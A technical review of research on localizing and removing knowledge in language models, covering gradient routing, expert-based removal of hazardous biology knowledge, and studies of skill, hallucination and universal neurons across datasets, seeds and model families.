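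Researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training. But it also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this harm grew with the amount of text routed. Another method, which gave forest stories their own expert, failed unless every story was labelled correctly, because the ordinary expert learned from the unlabelled forest stories.

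The results were less clear-cut in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and 1.94 on general text, so the deletion alone was not selective. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and tried to restore its biology knowledge with two examples. The damage that remained was selective, but the model had forgotten little biology. Its loss was 0.18 above the original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on general text, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%.

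Selective gradient masking, the method with the best result in Shilov and colleagues' comparison, changes two things. The first concerns the gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a feed-forward layer's output, the gradient for neuron i's output weights is

∂L/∂Vᵢ = aᵢg

Blocking the gradient at the activation aᵢ stops changes to a neuron's input weights but not to its output weights Vᵢ, so biology text can still alter the output weights of ordinary neurons. Shilov and colleagues block the gradients for both sets of weights on biology text, while unlabelled text can update every weight in the model. They also set the reserved weights to zero whenever the model trains on text labelled as unrelated to biology, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

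At any given loss on other subjects, this method produced a higher loss on biology than leaving biology articles out of training, whether or not related subjects were left out too. It needed about 6% more computing to reach the same performance on general text. A separate test used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the ordinary neurons as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in larger ones.

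*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports larger experiments, which train small added modules on top of frozen pretrained models of 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) proposes a modular design with brain-like specialization for reasoning, which is closer to a skill than knowledge of biology is.

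### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so Jin and colleagues developed a method called REX for finished mixture-of-experts models. For each expert i, they compare how often the router selects it on hazardous text and on general text:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

The developers copy the experts with the largest differences and weaken the originals by a fixed factor. In further training, hazardous text can change only the copies, while general text can change only the original experts and can't use the copies. Additional penalties train the router to send each kind of text to the right group. The developers can then keep the copies for authorized users and delete them from the public version.

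In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting these experts lowered accuracy on the hazardous-biology test by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3. The relocation is incomplete because some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in the attention layers. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model, which accounts for part of the final result.

After the same fine-tuning that undid most of RMU's effect, REX's score on the biology test rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. But REX's developers put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and delete them again afterwards, so those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that the model relearns. The comparison shows that developers can continue training their own model without restoring much of the knowledge. It doesn't show whether an outsider could restore it by fine-tuning the public version,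 which lacks those experts.

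## Consistency across datasets, training seeds, sizes and families

Most experiments on skill neurons describe one trained model and one set of test examples. How far their results apply elsewhere depends on three separate questions:

- **Datasets:** do two datasets that test the same skill select the same neurons in one model?
- **Matching neurons:** do separately trained models contain neurons that are active on the same inputs?
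- **Organization:** do models divide up skills in the same way, for example by using some of the same neurons for arithmetic and code, even if no neuron in one model has a counterpart in another?

Wang and colleagues average their results over "5 random trials", which vary the soft prompts but all use the same pretrained RoBERTa. The trials show that the results don't depend much on how prompt training starts. They don't show that a second RoBERTa, pretrained from other random weights, would contain similar neurons.

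### The same skill on other datasets

In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer repeated the search for skill neurons on RoBERTa-base and on the encoder of T5-base, the half of the model that reads the input. They used eight binary classification datasets: three of film reviews, two of paraphrases, two of ethical judgments, and QNLI. For each dataset, they took one soft prompt from earlier work and trained four more.

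RoBERTa and T5 both had skill neurons. RoBERTa's best ones predicted the labels about as well as the full model, and T5's did as well as the full model or slightly worse. Zeroing 1% to 15% of the neurons, starting with the most predictive, lowered accuracy much more than zeroing random ones.

The neuron rankings were also more similar for datasets of the same type, even though SST-2 contains single sentences and IMDB full reviews, and one paraphrase set comes from Quora and the other from news articles. The neurons therefore seem to respond to something more general than the style of one dataset. Correlations were generally higher in T5, which Ackermann and Ohmer suggest may be due to its sparse activations. A neuron that is always inactive ranks low for every task, which makes any two rankings look alike.

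They then used adversarial versions of three datasets, in which typos, synonyms, paraphrases or distracting text are meant to mislead a model without changing the right answer. They didn't train new prompts for these versions. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Dataset | RoBERTa: ordinary | RoBERTa: adversarial | T5: ordinary | T5: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
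| QNLI (questions and answers) | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

In T5, neurons that were predictive on the ordinary version of a dataset were usually predictive on the adversarial version too, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.07. Zeroing the neurons found on ordinary examples also hurt T5's performance on adversarial QQP and QNLI more than zeroing random neurons did. In RoBERTa, it hurt performance no more than zeroing random neurons, and sometimes less.

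Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial data, but their results offer limited support for this. The adversarial examples had been designed to fool models based on BERT and RoBERTa, so RoBERTa faced a harder test. RoBERTa also scored below 50% on all three datasets, so ablation had little skill to remove.

T5's advantage is also smaller than it looks. About 59% of the adversarial QQP examples have the same label, so always predicting that label would do as well as T5 did. On adversarial film reviews, T5 did no better than RoBERTa even though its neuron rankings stayed similar, so having the same predictive neurons is evidently not enough for a model to get the right answer.

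### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) studied neurons whose activity predicts that a model will answer a factual question wrongly, and tested how stable the list of these neurons is when the data change. Answering wrongly isn't a skill in the same sense as judging sentiment, but the methods for finding the two kinds of neurons are similar.

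They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two groups using the contributions of all 348,160 feed-forward neurons. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the classifier's weights, set nearly all the weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights formed the list.

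To measure stability, the researchers drew five random resamples of each dataset, repeated the neuron selection on each, and compared the resulting lists. They also counted how many listed neurons had a close substitute, meaning an unlisted neuron whose values correlated with the listed neuron's above 0.7 or below -0.7.

| Dataset | Neurons listed | Neurons with a close substitute | Jaccard index between resamples |
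|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 |

The substitutes help explain the instability. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. An L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons, and at most a quarter of the listed neurons were among those it ranked highest.

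The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.29. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Random lists of ten and eight neurons would share 0.0002 neurons on average, so four is far above chance. Even two resamples of TriviaQA had an index of only 0.47, so 0.29 is not much below what one could hope for.

The classifiers transferred better than the lists. The next table gives their AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5.

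| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

A classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the neuron lists for the two datasets did not overlap. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information, and two datasets can yield different lists even if the model processes them the same way. These scores overstate the transfer, because AUROC ignores the classifier's cutoff between right and wrong. With its original cutoff, the classifier trained on BioASQ did no better than guessing on the other two datasets.

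Evidence that the model needs these neurons is weak. Zeroing the nine neurons from another TriviaQA run lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, only one percentage point lower than zeroing random neurons from the same layers (48.2%). Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as significant and beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, rather than with zeroing random neurons.

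Three neurons appeared both in Gemma's list for TriviaQA and in MedGemma's list for BioASQ. MedGemma, a medical model, is a fine-tuned relative of Gemma and inherited its neurons, so this overlap doesn't show that separately trained models have matching neurons.

### Matching neurons between training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 Medium models to find out whether separately trained models have matching neurons. The models had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, the numbers that determine their initial weights. The researchers chose the conditions most favourable to finding matches because they assumed that models with larger differences would match less well.

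They ran 100 million tokens of mixed text through all five models and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For neuron i in one model and neuron j in another, they calculated the correlation

ρ(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ)

where μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. A neuron's best match in another model is the neuron with the highest ρ. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of models requires almost ten billion correlations.

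The best of 98,304 correlations will be fairly high even without a real counterpart, and it may only mean that the other model represents similar information somewhere in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. This replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons that contain roughly the same information. If a mixture matches neuron i as well as any real neuron does, individual neurons in the other model have no special connection with it. The excess correlation is

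excess(i) = average over the other models of (best ρ with a neuron − best ρ with a mixture)

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the other four models have correlations of 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.84, and its best mixtures have correlations of 0.24, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.26. The averages are 0.81 and 0.23, so the excess is 0.58. The researchers call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled.

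By this definition, 1,253 neurons (slightly over 1%) in one GPT-2 Medium model were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had good matches in all the others, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

These percentages are for individual neurons. If one model represents a feature with one neuron and another spreads it over five, the single neuron will have no close counterpart even though both models represent the feature.

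### What universal neurons do

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

- **Single tokens:** the commonest family, active on one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and to tokens starting with it.
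- **Previous token:** active, for example, right after a comma.
- **Position:** active at certain distances from the start of the text.
- **Grammar:** active on negation, plurals or particular verb forms.
- **Subject matter:** active in medical text, say, or on places in Japan.

In later layers, almost all universal neurons had a clear effect on groups of output tokens. Some made a group more likely, such as numbers that could be years, and others made a group less likely, such as tokens containing an opening bracket. Other neurons changed how confident a prediction was while leaving the order of the likely tokens mostly unchanged, and some could effectively switch off an attention head.

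None of these families is a skill such as judging sentiment or drawing inferences. The grammar neurons come closest, since a neuron that responds to plurals might help with subject-verb agreement, but nobody tested whether the models needed these neurons for agreement. The absence of skills from the list is weak evidence that no skill neuron is universal, because the several hundred automated tests included no labelled tasks. They used labels from the vocabulary and a grammar parser, and some for topics and sources. The researchers also say they left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

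Correlation over general text could also miss matching skill neurons. For example, two models might each have a neuron that separates favourable from unfavourable reviews with 90% accuracy, but one neuron might also respond to dates and the other to chemical names. Their activations over 100 million tokens may then hardly correlate, in which case neither would count as universal even though both are skill neurons for sentiment.

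No published study appears to have searched for skill neurons in models pretrained from different seeds. Yao and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement is probably the closest, since it covers ten training runs of Pythia-410M, but they chose neurons by their effect on one grammatical choice rather than by predictivity. A direct test would take fairly little compute, because GPT-2 models with different seeds are public. One could train soft prompts for the same tasks in each model, then compare how predictive the best neurons are and which layers they are in. Correlating these neurons' activations across models, using only task examples, would then show whether they match on the task, even if they respond differently to other text.

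### Universal neurons during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined five training runs of GPT-2 Small at three checkpoints, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. The researchers used 5 million tokens and compared one model with each of the other four separately. The table gives the average percentage of neurons that counted as universal at three thresholds of excess correlation.

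| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The percentage depends much more on the threshold than on the checkpoint. The models already had most of their final number of universal neurons at the first checkpoint, but that was a quarter of the way through training, so the figures can't be used to tell when these neurons first appeared. The 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% for GPT-2 Small in the earlier study, because that study averaged a neuron's excess correlation over all four other models.

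More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The set of universal neurons was much more stable than the sets of neurons for Python constructs that Wilam followed, which kept changing throughout training. But the measures differ, because a neuron stays universal if it still has a close match in the other model, even if both neurons now respond to something else.

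Nandan and colleagues also zeroed the universal neurons, which substantially changed the model's predictions and raised its loss. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. This fits the earlier finding that single-token neurons are concentrated in the first two layers, where they seem to add information about each token that all later layers can use.

Their comparison with other neurons is harder to accept. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 Small works almost normally with about 6% of its feed-forward neurons. But when Wild and Anderson zeroed a random 30% of neurons in their model, its performance collapsed. Perhaps the GPT-2 Small researchers zeroed fewer non-universal neurons than their description implies.

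Universal neurons also tend to have unusually large weights, so zeroing them might do more damage whether or not other models have counterparts. Zeroing an equal number of non-universal neurons with similar weights in the same layers would be a fairer comparison. Because the tests used general text, they don't show whether universal neurons matter more for some tasks than for others.

### Agreement between six large models

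Models can be organized similarly even though they don't share neurons. Han and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how much the neurons for each pair of tasks overlap in six models, then calculated Kendall's τ between the indices for every two models. The average τ was 0.70. Ignoring ties, this means that if two task pairs are chosen at random and ranked by overlap, the order is the same in both models about 85% of the time. For the effects of ablating one task's neurons on another task, the average τ was 0.59, which means the order is the same about 80% of the time.

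Part of this agreement comes from the broad division into language and three kinds of reasoning. The 46 tasks form 1,035 pairs, 290 within a domain and 745 across domains. Suppose that in both models, every pair within a domain overlapped more than every pair across domains, but the rankings were otherwise unrelated. The average τ would then be

290 × 745 / (1,035 × 1,034 / 2) ≈ 0.40

A similar calculation for the ablation effects also gives about 0.40. The observed values are higher, so the models agree on more than the four domains. This finer agreement might come from how the models solve the tasks or from the wording and format of the prompts, which were the same for all six models. Calculating τ between these models and GPT-2 Small, which fails at the reasoning tasks, would help distinguish these explanations.

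Han and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for this agreement. At least for the ablation effects, these are approximations that assume independent observations. Each task belongs to 45 pairs, so the observations are not independent and the p-values are probably too low. Agreement this strong is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The results for individual models tell much the same story. Overlap is the Jaccard index (%), and losses are in percentage points.

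| Model | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Loss within domains | Loss across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 23.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.9 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 26.4 | 2.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 25.8 | 2.3 | 11.2 |
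| Mistral-Large-123B | 12.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 23.1 | 2.7 | 8.5 |

In every model, overlap within domains was at least 3.5 times the overlap across domains, and the losses differed by a factor of at least six, so no single model is responsible for the average result. The ranking of the models is less meaningful because they weren't all tested on the same tasks. OLMo has the highest ratios, but it performed well enough to be included on only 35 of the 46 tasks, while Qwen2.5-72B qualified on all of them.

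### Why a list of neurons doesn't transfer

Two models can have exactly the same pattern of neuron sharing between tasks even if their skill neurons have no index numbers in common. The table shows an invented example with four neurons per task.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| B | 12, 31, 45, 60 | 18, 45, 60, 77 | 22, 39, 81, 94 |

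In both models, addition and subtraction share two of the six neurons in their combined set, for a Jaccard index of 0.33, and neither shares any with subject-verb agreement. The overlaps are identical, but ablating neurons 1 to 4 in model B would not affect its addition neurons.

The numbers differ because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-32B have the same dimensions, 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, so one could apply a list of Qwen's 1,769 addition neurons directly to OLMo. About two of those positions would hold one of OLMo's top addition neurons by chance.

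Translating the list of skill neurons to another model would require finding each neuron's counterpart by its activations. If only 1% to 5% of neurons have a counterpart even in a model that differs just by its random seed, most neurons on the list would have none. Skill neurons could be more likely than average to have counterparts, but nobody has measured this.

Agreement between models is still useful when pruning a skill from a new model. An engineer has to locate the skill's neurons again, but results from other models suggest which other tasks the pruning is most likely to harm.

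### Models of different sizes

The six large models include two same-family pairs, and the ratios change differently with size in each. From Qwen2.5-32B to 72B, the overlap ratio fell from 4.8 to 4.1 and the loss ratio hardly changed. From Mistral Small to Mistral Large, both ratios rose. Mistral Small came out half a year after Mistral Large, however, so size may not be the main difference between them. These results give no evidence that specialization by domain steadily increases or decreases between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

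GPT-2 Small had more than three times the share of universal neurons that GPT-2 Medium did. Gurnee and colleagues consider it possible that these neurons become rarer as models grow, and they cite earlier work that found good verbal descriptions for fewer neurons in larger models. But Pythia-160M, which is close to GPT-2 Small in size, had about the same share as GPT-2 Medium. Gurnee and colleagues regard the question as open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

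One pattern did hold across model sizes. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that make a group of tokens more likely became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that make a group less likely outnumbered them near the end. Largely the same sequence appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers identified these neurons from their output weights alone, so they didn't have to match individual neurons between models.

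Matching individual neurons across sizes and families is harder. The number of pairs grows quickly with model size, and models from different families often split text into different tokens, so their activations can't be compared token by token. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) attempts such matching among Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. It counts two neurons as a match if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Every neuron has nearest neighbours, however distant, so neurons matched by this rule alone can be much less similar than neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5. The numbers of matches under the two criteria are therefore not comparable, and neither criterion tests whether matched neurons predict the labels of the same task.
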